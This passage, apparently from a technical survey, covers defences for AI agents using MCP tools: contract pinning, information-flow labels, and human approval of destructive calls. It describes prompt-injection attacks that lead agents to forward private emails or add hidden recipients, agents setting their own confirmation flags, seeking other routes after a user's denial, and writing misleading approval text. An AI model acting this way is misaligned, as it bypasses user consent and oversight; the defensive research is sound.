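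Both figures depend heavily on which cases Gupta chose. The faults correspond closely to the checks in the table, and 8 of them involve the shape of the arguments. The test therefore confirms that the checks work as intended, but it can't show how many real changes they would catch. None of the 45 cases has a changed specification file, so turning off the fingerprint check didn't change the score. In a separate test, Gupta edited a specification while the gate was running, and its verdicts stayed the same until it was restarted.

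The gate misses three kinds of problem that a real deployment is likely to have:

- **The backend changes behind an unchanged interface.** A tool can keep its name, schema and read-only declaration while its code starts writing to a database. The request still satisfies the contract, so the gate allows it.
- **The request omits its side-effect level.** The gate compares levels only if the request includes one. Likewise, a missing confirmation flag doesn't count as missing confirmation. The MCP hints handle this better, because a missing hint has the cautious value. A host could also take the level from the approved contract and ignore the request's own claim.
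- **The host ignores the verdict.** Gupta's gate returns a decision and leaves it to the host to stop the call. It even answers a blocked request with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a host that looks only at the status code will go ahead.

### Changes that a fingerprint can't reveal

The first of these gaps occurs in ordinary software. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared releases of DBHub, an MCP server for databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 accepts a certain call and changes the database, while version 0.22.6 rejects the same call. The relevant part of the tool's definition is identical in both versions, so comparing definitions would not reveal the difference.

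Bhatt and colleagues also found that the meaning of a call can change while it waits for approval. In version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server, a request to create a repository makes it private unless the request specifies otherwise. In version 1.3, the same request makes it public. Suppose the model writes the call for version 1.4, and an administrator rolls the server back while the user is deciding. The user approves a private repository and gets a public one, even though there was no attack and the call is valid in both versions. This is a good reason for clients to refuse older versions by default, but Bhatt and colleagues leave that choice to each client's policy.

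Kim and Kang tested four ways of handling six such calls after a change of version. In three of them the new repository would stay private, and in the other three it would become public:

| Policy | Safe calls completed | Harmful calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Run a call only on the version it was written for | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reject the other version for all calls | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Accept the other version for all calls | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
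| Check each call against the other version's effects | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last policy is Kim and Kang's own. It uses the source code to determine what the other version would do with the call's exact arguments, and allows the switch only if those effects fit what the call was meant to do. The host must also have named that version as a possible successor when the model wrote the call, and may use it only after the original version has been retired. Later decisions can remove versions from the list of possible successors but can't add any.

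The policy requires source code and a reviewed profile for each server, which many teams won't have. A simpler precaution covers the GitHub case, where both versions made the repository private when the call explicitly specified it. A contract can require every argument that affects a side effect, so that no call depends on a default.

When a tool's source code isn't available, a host can test its behaviour instead. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's responses to a set of test calls when someone approves the tool, then later repeats a secret selection of those calls and compares the responses. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools on 16 real servers changed their responses even though the servers' version numbers were fixed. Some of these changes may have come from online services that the packages rely on, which can change even when a package's version is fixed.

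Test calls can also miss new side effects, because a tool that starts sending copies of its input to another company can return the same responses as before. A shop also needs a test account for `issue_refund` so that test calls don't refund real money.

### Approving, pinning, re-checking and withdrawing a contract

MCP leaves most of this work to the host. Since July 2026, every list of tools has come with a period during which the host may reuse it, but Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this period a hint and lets a server change its tools sooner. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* recommends, but doesn't require, that a server which offers change notifications send one when its tools change before the period ends. Whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason to ask again or a security event is still a topic for the MCP project's Security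 Interest Group.

Until there is a standard answer, a shop could keep a record like this for each tool (the format is an illustration):

```yaml
tool: issue_refund
contract_version: 4
status: approved                # later: retired or revoked
contract_sha256: "..."
definition_sha256: "..."
package: { version: 2.3.1, sha256: "..." }
server_host: tools.shop.example
settings: { refund_emails: on }
test_calls: refund_tests_v4
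approved_by: payments_team
```

The record would go through these steps:

1. **Approve.** Someone other than the tool's author compares the contract with the code or a sandbox run, and signs it. The signing key and the approved contracts belong in a place that neither the agent nor the tool's server can write to. The reviewer also records any settings that change the effects, such as the one for refund emails.
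2. **Pin.** The host loads the contract from the shop's own store and installs exactly the approved package. The shop can't pin the code on someone else's server, but it can pin the server's address and the tool's definition. Kraishan recommends pinning addresses and packages and showing the user any deviation.
3. **Re-check after a change.** The host compares fingerprints when it connects and whenever it fetches a new list of tools. If one differs, the gate holds calls to that tool and a reviewer sees the old and new text side by side. A new server address requires fresh consent. The host must prepare the text in the same way each time, because differences in whitespace alone caused 34 of the 781 mismatches that Bharti first counted.
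4. **Re-check on a schedule.** The shop repeats its test calls, perhaps weekly, and looks at the test account as well as the responses. It does the same after changing a setting at the payment company, since no fingerprint of the tool covers that setting.
5. **Replace everything together.** When a new version passes review, the host switches the contract, fingerprint and schema in one step, an approach that Gupta suggests but hasn't tested. Otherwise a call might arrive when the new schema is active and the old limits still apply. If a call is still waiting for approval, the model writes it again under the new contract and the user decides again.
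6. **Withdraw.** For a routine retirement, the host stops accepting new calls and lets those already running finish. If the tool is dangerous, the host also rejects every call that hasn't started. The signature on a withdrawn contract remains valid, so the gate needs a list of withdrawn versions to stop anyone from bringing one back. The shop should cancel the tool's payment key too, because the payment company will then refuse refunds even from a host that ignores the gate.

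## Controlling combinations of tools in one session

An agent can leak data even when every contract in its session is accurate, signed and up to date. Suppose the shop's agent has two mail tools. `search_emails` returns messages from a support worker's mailbox and changes nothing, so its author correctly declares it read-only. `send_email` sends a message to any address, so its author correctly declares that it changes things and reaches the outside world.

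A worker asks the agent to summarize the day's complaints. One complaint contains an instruction for the agent to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. The agent searches again, finds the email and sends it. The search and email-sending tools both worked as declared, and the leak came from passing the output of one to the other.

A leak like this doesn't require an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can carry credentials from one system into another just by combining its tools as the task requires, even though each read or write permission is harmless by itself.

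### Three conditions for data theft

The programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" also gave the best-known description of this risk. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data from an agent that meets three conditions:

- It has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can send data out.

A mailbox meets the first two conditions, because it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. The third is easy to meet, because any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. GitHub's MCP server met all three conditions by itself, since it could read public issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

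Vendors usually fixed such attacks in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. Nobody does this for users who combine tools from several vendors, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

The conditions apply to a session, meaning one conversation and everything the model has read in it. `search_emails` can't leak anything in a session that has no way to send data out, and an attacker gains little from `send_email` in a session without private data. The developers of these tools can't know what else a user has installed. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations makes the same point and mentions a demonstration that needed only a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code.

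A host could refuse to load any set of tools that meets all three conditions. MCP's hints are too coarse for that, because none marks private data and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish reading from sending. Even with better hints, the rule would forbid most useful office agents. A less drastic approach is to track what the model has read and restrict its calls accordingly.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system named FIDES that uses two kinds of information-flow label. A secrecy label records who may read the data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

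1. Each tool result arrives with both labels. An email's permitted readers might be its sender and recipients, and its text is untrusted.
2. The host combines these labels with the session's own label. Someone may read the combination only if they may read every part of it, and it is trusted only if every part is.
3. Whatever the model writes next gets the session's label, because the host can't reliably determine which parts of the input influenced the output.
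4. Before each call, a gate compares the labels with the tool's policy.

In symbols, the second step is:

```text
readers(session) := readers(session) ∩ readers(result)
trusted(session) := trusted(session) and trusted(result)
```

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One requires a trusted session for any call with consequences, such as a payment. The other requires that everyone who receives data from a call be allowed to read it. For `send_email`, the shop could require both policies to be met, or either one. If either is enough, a worker can deliberately send a secret to an outsider, as long as the session contains no text from outsiders, which could have suggested sending it.

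Suppose the shop accepts either one. A worker asks the agent to email the price list to Dana, the manager, and then read a supplier's message about a lamp recall. An attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and put an instruction in that message for the agent to reply with the shop's prices.

| Call | Verdict | Label of the result | Session's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | Anyone may read, trusted |
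| 1. `read_price_list` | Allowed, as it only reads | Staff, trusted | Staff, trusted |
| 2. `send_email` with the prices to Dana | Allowed, as the session is trusted and Dana is on the staff | Anyone, trusted | Staff, trusted |
| 3. `search_emails` for "lamp recall" | Allowed, as it only reads | The worker and the supplier, untrusted | The worker, untrusted |
| 4. `send_email` with the prices to the supplier | Refused | – | The worker, untrusted |

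After the third call, the worker is the only person allowed to read both the price list and the supplier's message, so the fourth call fails the secrecy policy. It also fails the trust policy, because the session now contains an outsider's text. Either failure is enough for the gate to block the email without detecting the injection.

The labels don't stop every leak, because someone who can observe which calls the agent makes may still learn a little from the pattern. To prevent that, the host would have to forbid nearly all publicly visible calls once the agent had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues also trust the tools and their descriptions, so their guarantee doesn't cover a mail tool that secretly copies its messages to a third party.

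### The main objection: labels accumulate

After the third call, the gate would also block a legitimate email to Dana about the recall, because she isn't permitted to read the supplier's message and the session is no longer trusted. The gate would have allowed an email to her one step earlier, so which tasks the agent can finish depends on the order of its calls.

A session's list of readers can shrink but never grow, and reading more data can't restore the session's trust level, so in a long session the agent may end up able to read but not to act.

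The 2025 tests of FIDES put numbers on this. They used GPT-4o, by now an old model, on AgentDojo, the benchmark for prompt injection. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
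| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Checking labels reduced successful injections against the ordinary agent from 152 to zero. That result was almost guaranteed because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to choose its labels without a list of the attacks.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, found a similar drawback with a different design, in which the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Turning on flow control reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that act on outside data, which many ordinary tasks require.

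Clearing the labels at the end of each conversation would be dangerous. In an example from the same paper, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the label is gone, the account number looks like part of the agent's own trusted notes. Girrens and Wang therefore store each result together with its label. On tasks spanning several requests, this held attack success to 0.2%, but task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

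### Letting the agent work with text it hasn't read

The session's label tightens only when the model reads something, so one reply to the objection is to have the model read less. FIDES does this in addition to checking labels. When a result would tighten the label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the model can write a call that contains the variable's name, and the host fills in the emails' text. The policy can require the recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message.

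Some tasks require a model to understand the text. FIDES can pass the variable to a second model that has no tools, and store the answer in another variable. The design also lets the host restrict that answer to a fixed type. If the only question is whether an email asks for a meeting, the main model receives a yes or a no. An attacker who wrote the email can cause the wrong answer but can't get an instruction through. (The second model is still open to manipulation, so a malicious email could make it return an empty summary.)

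FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with the same kind of checks, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger model. It did worse on travel tasks with GPT-4o. Many travel tools are allowed to run even in an untrusted session, so hiding data brought little benefit there, and the model often mishandled the variables.

Hiding outside text doesn't help when that text has to determine what the agent does. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. A gate can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one by the labels alone, so I would not count its refusals of these tasks as defects of the method.

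### Counting approvals instead of failures

A person can approve a call that fails a check. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier studies overlooked this. Those studies required the protected agent to finish without help and compared it with an unprotected agent that never had to ask. Real products often ask before every consequential call, so labels can reduce the number of approvals by showing which calls don't need one.

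The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed, and how many tasks it completed without any. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, they found:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
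| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is an agent built on FIDES. FIDES doesn't show the model the tools' policies, so the model sometimes opens a variable needlessly and is then barred from making later calls. Prudentia gives the model each tool's policy and the session's current label. Before opening a variable, the model is meant to explain why it has to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

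Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, and each one needs a consequential call. If the user endorses the email, the host marks it as trusted and the agent can do all ten. Otherwise, the user has to approve ten calls.

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). However, the count gives every approval equal weight. Someone who endorses an email vouches for all of its text, and if they overlook an injection, the agent may follow it without asking again. Approving calls individually at least lets them see each action. The study didn't measure this risk because it assumed that people would stop any call that came from an injection.

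### Recovering after a refusal

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a permitted way to proceed when it refuses a call. Its contracts state the label a tool's result will have, the effects to record when the tool succeeds, and the requirements for the call. A requirement can concern the session's trust, the recipients, earlier steps or an approval.

APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it calculates the label the session would have afterwards. This matters for a tool that both reads and sends, such as one that fetches a confidential legal packet and emails it to outside lawyers. The session may contain nothing secret before the call, so a check of the current label would allow the call, and the tool would send the packet before the label changed. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model can read it, in case it differs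 from the contract.

Many tools have no labels. APPA marks their results as unknown, which is neither trusted nor untrusted, and lets the agent continue. When a later call depends on the missing label, APPA runs a classifier or rule that the company has registered to supply it. The company also limits how permissive that label can be. If no rule applies, APPA refuses the call. A team can begin with unlabelled tools and write contracts only where refusals block useful work, though a carelessly written rule can still leak private data.

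If a call fails because the session isn't trusted or a recipient isn't a permitted reader, reading more can't help, since each new result can only remove readers or trust. The gate instead searches the routes that the company has registered and reports those that would work:

- Someone with the authority to do so approves this exact call. The approval works once and leaves the session's label unchanged.
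- An approved program transforms the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent completes a missing step, such as logging a legal clearance before it sends contract terms.
- The agent does the risky reading in a separate branch.

A branch is a temporary copy of the conversation that starts with the conversation's label. Suppose an agent must read a public bug report and then file an internal ticket. Before the branch reads the report, the main conversation fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component from a closed list. The branch reads the report and returns only those values, and APPA discards the rest.

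This resembles the restricted answers in FIDES and has the same weakness, because a hijacked branch can still return a false severity level. The company must decide whether to treat such values as trusted. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its side effects, such as an email it has already sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three current models on 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and 20 business scenarios of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs protected by APPA. Attacks succeeded in 30% to 69% of runs, depending on the benchmark and model, when the agents had no protection and a prompt encouraged them to follow instructions they came across. With APPA, the agents completed 64% to 77% of the runs on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on the business scenarios.

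Recovery accounted for much of the work APPA completed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the business runs. This fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the suggested routes, although no attacks succeeded in either case.

APPA also did far better on these scenarios than two configurations based on FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. This comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the scenarios test features that APPA was designed to have, such as sending something exactly once, and the FIDES policies in the test didn't include rules for them.

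The researchers left out AgentDojo partly because its standard injections failed against GPT-5.6 Luna in all 160 unprotected office runs. Stronger attacks worked on the same model in the tests of PACE, so this result doesn't mean that newer models can do without labels.

APPA records an effect only if the tool reports success. If a tool sends an email but its reply is lost, a second email can therefore be sent despite a rule that allows only one, unless the tool uses an idempotency key.

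### SEP-1913: labels in tool responses

In both FIDES and APPA, whoever runs the agent supplies the labels. SEP-1913, one of the open proposals on MCP's tool annotations, would have servers send them. The summary that SamMorrowDrums attached to the draft lists five fields for a tool's result: `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint`, `openWorldHint`, `maliciousActivityHint` and `attribution`. Requests could also carry labels showing where the server's input came from.

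A server could also label each item in a result separately. If a mail search returns a colleague's memo and a stranger's complaint, the host could show the model the memo and hold back the complaint. If the whole result had only one label, the host would have to treat the memo as a stranger's text too.

Model Context Protocol (2026) summarizes the rules for combining labels during a session:

- **Sensitivity** can rise but never fall.
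- **True-or-false hints** combine by union, so one private result makes the whole session private.
- **Attribution** accumulates, so the session keeps a list of its sources.

These rules resemble those in FIDES, and the objection about accumulation applies to them too. The listed fields also don't include a set of permitted readers. A host could learn that a message is private but not that Dana may read it, so it would need its own directory to decide whether to allow an email to her.

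To enforce the rules, a host also has to know which tools can send data out. The same post describes a possible `egressHint` for this.

SEP-1913 is still a draft in the Model Context Protocol charter, but some experimental code exists. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted a Python library that attaches the labels, combines them and applies policies, along with an example server for a clinic.

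Like the four hints, these labels would be only as reliable as the server that sends them. A shop can instead assign labels in its own host. For `search_emails`, it could mark every message from outside the company as untrusted and take the permitted readers from the message's address fields. It should verify the sender's address first, because an attacker can forge it.

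## Asking a person before a destructive call

When a contract or a label check can't determine whether a call is acceptable, the usual solution is to hold the call and ask a person. In MCP, either the host or the server can ask, but often neither does.

### Where the question can come from

The host can show a dialog before it forwards a call. The server can also ask, through a mechanism called elicitation, in which it gives the host a question for the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how this has worked since the July revision. For a tool that deletes files, it goes like this:

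1. The host sends the server a call to `delete_file`.
2. The server returns a question instead of a result, such as "Delete contracts.pdf for good?"
3. The host shows the question and makes clear which server it comes from.
4. The user accepts, declines or dismisses the question.
5. The host sends the whole call again, this time with the answer.
6. The server deletes the file if the user accepted.

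The server may ask the user only if the host has declared that it supports elicitation. Otherwise, the standard doesn't specify whether the server should proceed or refuse. Host dialogs are optional too, because MCP only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The server also can't tell whether the host has already shown a dialog.

An MCP server and its client can each leave confirmation to the other. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many clients don't. A database server in the official registry asks the user before it drops a database, but drops it without asking if the client doesn't support elicitation, the MCP feature that relays a server's questions to the user. Cline, a popular coding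 assistant, neither relays such questions nor prompts before MCP calls by default, so a user who connects it to that server can lose a database without being asked.

### How servers confirm destructive calls

Yao and colleagues measured both sides by reading source code. They began with the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry and kept the 17,554 that were public, active, original and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 of these with the most stars and a random 800 of the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in this sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers set aside 100 they had used to develop the program and drew 366 of the others for closer study.

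They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Of the 366 tools, 269 qualified. The researchers sorted them into five tiers and estimated each tier's share of all destructive tools:

| Tier | What the server does by default | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% |
| T1 | Declares the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
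| T2 | Requires something the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs anyway | 0.2% |
| T4 | Runs only if a person has approved | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side, with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, and T0's share could be anywhere from 43% to 88%. One reason is that the flagging program missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool. They corrected the estimate for these misses, so it depends heavily on those 40 repositories, although leaving out any one of them kept the total between 87% and 91%.

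Two language models from different companies labelled the tools independently. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on its tier in 95%, and a third model settled the disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. Their labels matched the models' on tier for 58 of the 60 tools, and on destructiveness for 51 of the 56 they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labelled a reversible or harmless action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools labelled destructive. The models also assigned the right tier to all 24 tools and 30 artificial servers in a test with known answers.

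Only 21 of the 1,000 repositories use elicitation to ask a person before a destructive action, and 168 of their tools do so by default. When the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept a flag from the model instead, 30 run anyway, and 38 don't run.

### How hosts confirm them

The researchers also had an AI coding agent trace an ordinary MCP call through 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were SDKs (kits for building agents). A second agent from another company checked 20 of the hosts and reached the same result on all of them.

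By default, 32 of the 41 have no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all of the SDKs. Seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls, among them the code editor VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Qwen Code has a language model decide. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's hints:

```text
run without asking if the tool is
    read-only and not destructive, or
    non-destructive and closed-world
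otherwise ask
```

Under this rule, deleting a file requires a dialog, but looking up an order doesn't. The second condition makes up for a weakness in `destructiveHint`. An author who reads its definition literally might mark `issue_refund` as non-destructive, because a refund only adds a record. Codex CLI would still show the dialog, as it would for sending an email, because the tool deals with the outside world. A dishonest author can avoid the dialog with false hints, so the rule suits only servers that the user has reason to trust.

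Marking a tool as destructive made no difference on the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, so a tool author who relies on this hint gets no extra protection there.

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs where the host is an application, nothing enforces approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9% of them, and the server does in 2.9%. Across all 41 hosts, the share without enforced approval is 74.9%. These figures count pairs, not users or calls, and depend on the choice of hosts. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Cursor and Claude Code, lowers the share for applications to 47.5%.

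The researchers tested agents without an approval step. The agent had to read a list of notes in which they had planted an instruction to delete a second note. Five low-cost models, running through four SDKs, deleted that note in 479 of 1,200 runs.

### Why a confirmation flag is no approval

Tools in tier T2 do not act unless the call contains an argument such as `confirm: true`. The model writes all the arguments of a call, so it can write this one as well. Some tools return a preview with a token that the caller must send back, but the model can also send back the token.

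In the live runs, models succeeded in 127 of 169 attempted deletions on a server with such a flag, even though the injected text never mentioned the flag. It appeared in both the tool's schema and its refusal message, and the models set it. For the deletion the user had requested, one model set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user.

A preview may help a model catch a mistake. But an approval has to arrive through a channel that the model can't write to, so if the model can set a confirmation flag itself, the contract should list that flag as an ordinary argument.

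### What different defaults would change

Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of three changes. The table gives their results for applications. Its last column shows how often the user would be asked about tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive.

| Default | Destructive, unapproved | Destructive, refused | Not destructive, user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
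| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the hints mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation barely helps because so few tools use it. Prompting for every tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive catches most of the destructive tools that would otherwise run without a prompt. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with hints that wrongly mark them as safe. Including the tools the program missed raises this share to at least 10.6% across all hosts. Codex CLI's stricter rule would probably catch some of them, since it also prompts for tools labeled non-destructive but open-world.

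The drawback is that the figure in the last column rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. That column doesn't even include plain lookups, which would also trigger a dialog if they lacked the hints.

### Prompt fatigue

An approval dialog protects the user only if somebody reads it. Yao and colleagues measure whether an approval step exists, not whether anyone pays attention to it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does little to show that users approve prompts without reading them.

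In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic published the results in support of a product decision. Even so, human approval can't be the main defence if reviewers miss most dangerous calls.

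People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of the 290 reports it examined to user review. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

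Prompting the user unless a tool is marked safe is still a better default than running everything, because a user who sees a dialog can at least object. But a team that adopts this default should then reduce the number of dialogs by correcting the hints on its own servers and enforcing limits in code. People seem to engage with rarer, more meaningful questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the plan rejections may concern quality rather than safety.

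Anthropic replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that evaluates each action. In the same study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, while blocking 0.4% of ordinary calls. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

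All this supports the refund contract's rule that only larger refunds need a person.

### When a server should refuse

If a server can't ask the user, the principle of fail-safe defaults suggests that it should refuse the call. Applying this rule to every destructive tool would block 71% of the pairs with applications. The server would also refuse some calls that the user had approved in the host's own dialog, because it has no information about that dialog.

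A server should therefore refuse only when nobody can undo the action and no tight limit bounds the harm. Even then, it can instead return a preview without acting, or send the user to a web approval page, which works with any host. A company that runs both the server and the host can also set a server option to record that the host always prompts the user. That option should be off until someone has checked the host. Yao and colleagues propose that MCP let hosts declare this themselves, so that servers could refuse only when no person was asked.

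An agent should never treat the lack of an answer as approval. A user who closes the dialog hasn't approved anything, and in an unattended run there is nobody to ask. Codex CLI refused the test deletions when it ran without an interactive user. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) adds that stopping an agent should withdraw its open approval requests, so that approving one afterward has no effect.

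A refusal also has to apply across tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial. If the user declines `delete_file`, the agent may try to delete the file through the terminal. This is another reason for complete mediation.

### Showing the user the real action

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the agent writes the text of the dialog. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) describes an agent that asks to "Apply the recommended editor settings". The actual command decodes a hidden string, downloads a program from an attacker's site and runs it.

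Weng's remedy is a property named Consent Integrity, which has four conditions:

- A trusted program outside the agent writes the description from the action itself.
- The description includes every fact relevant to security, such as network access or permanent deletion.
- The agent can't alter the dialog or answer it.
- The approval is valid only for that exact action.

To meet the last condition, the program computes a fingerprint of the approved action and refuses any action whose fingerprint differs. The second condition is the hard one because no program can explain every command. Weng therefore settles for a weaker version, in which the program marks any command it can't explain as uninspectable and asks the user.

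Weng's prototype implements the analysis, the description and the fingerprint, but relies on every action passing through it and on the agent being unable to interfere with the dialog. On 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, the prototype let 10.0% through without a warning, all of which used a program on its list of trusted tools. On 28,798 examples of normal commands, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on that list. Adding programs to the list would reduce needless prompts but let more attacks through.

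The "uninspectable" label was nearly useless as a warning, because it appeared on about 60% of the abusive commands and a larger share of the normal ones. Specific warnings were more informative, appearing on about 30% of the abusive commands and 9% of the normal ones. Tools with structured arguments should be easier to describe than shell commands, because a gate can read arguments such as the recipient and the amount directly.

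### Binding the approval to the call

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system for such tools, named ASU. A refund would pass through it like this:

1. The agent sends the call to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway converts the call to a standard form, with the tool, every argument, the recipients, the user and an expiry time. It stores this record and computes its fingerprint.
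3. The agent receives only an identifier for the pending request.
4. The user opens a page on their phone, which shows a card that the gateway has generated from the record. The agent's own explanation appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that includes the fingerprint, using a passkey (a cryptographic key that stays under the control of the user's device).
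6. When the agent repeats the request, the gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway refuses.

The card matters most when the agent misrepresents what a call will do. In one test, a user asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an attacker. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the call when they saw the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw the card. Over a larger set of attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. When they saw the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

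A separate test used simulated human approvers and forged descriptions. When the approver compared the card with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the card and 3% with ASU. When the approver instead believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, ASU did no better than the agent's own card. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate with ASU to 5%, so leaving it out is the more cautious design.

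Binding each approval to a specific call stopped every attempt to swap or reuse an approved call, whereas approvals tied only to the session stopped none. Four of the eight approval mechanisms where the researchers could measure binding let someone change the call after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for instance, run whatever arguments are in storage when the agent resumes.

The phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted dialog on the user's own computer, but none of the tests involved a compromised display on that computer. Flooding a simulated approver with requests worked 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests. None of these tests involved people, so they don't show how often a real user would read the card.

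MCP's elicitation provides none of this automatically. Kodathala and colleagues had a test server request approval for two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account. The two questions were identical, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The arguments could also change between the question and the answer, since the host now sends each call twice. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) advises servers to return a protected piece of text with the question and check it when the call comes back. The text should contain the user's identity, a short expiry and a fingerprint of the important arguments. A server that needs each answer to work only once has to enforce that separately.

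### When an approved call has a new effect

The effect of an approved call can change with the data, not just with the tool's version or settings. Suppose a user approves deleting all orders marked as tests, and a colleague marks twenty more before the call runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes this problem as stale consent and proposes a dry run of risky actions, so that the user approves the result. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties the approval to the state of the data as well. If a user approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment.

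A shop could combine these ideas in an approval record for a 30-dollar refund (the format is an illustration):

```yaml
tool: issue_refund
shown_to_user:
  refund: 30.00 USD to the card used for order 1187
  already_refunded: 0.00 of 80.00 USD
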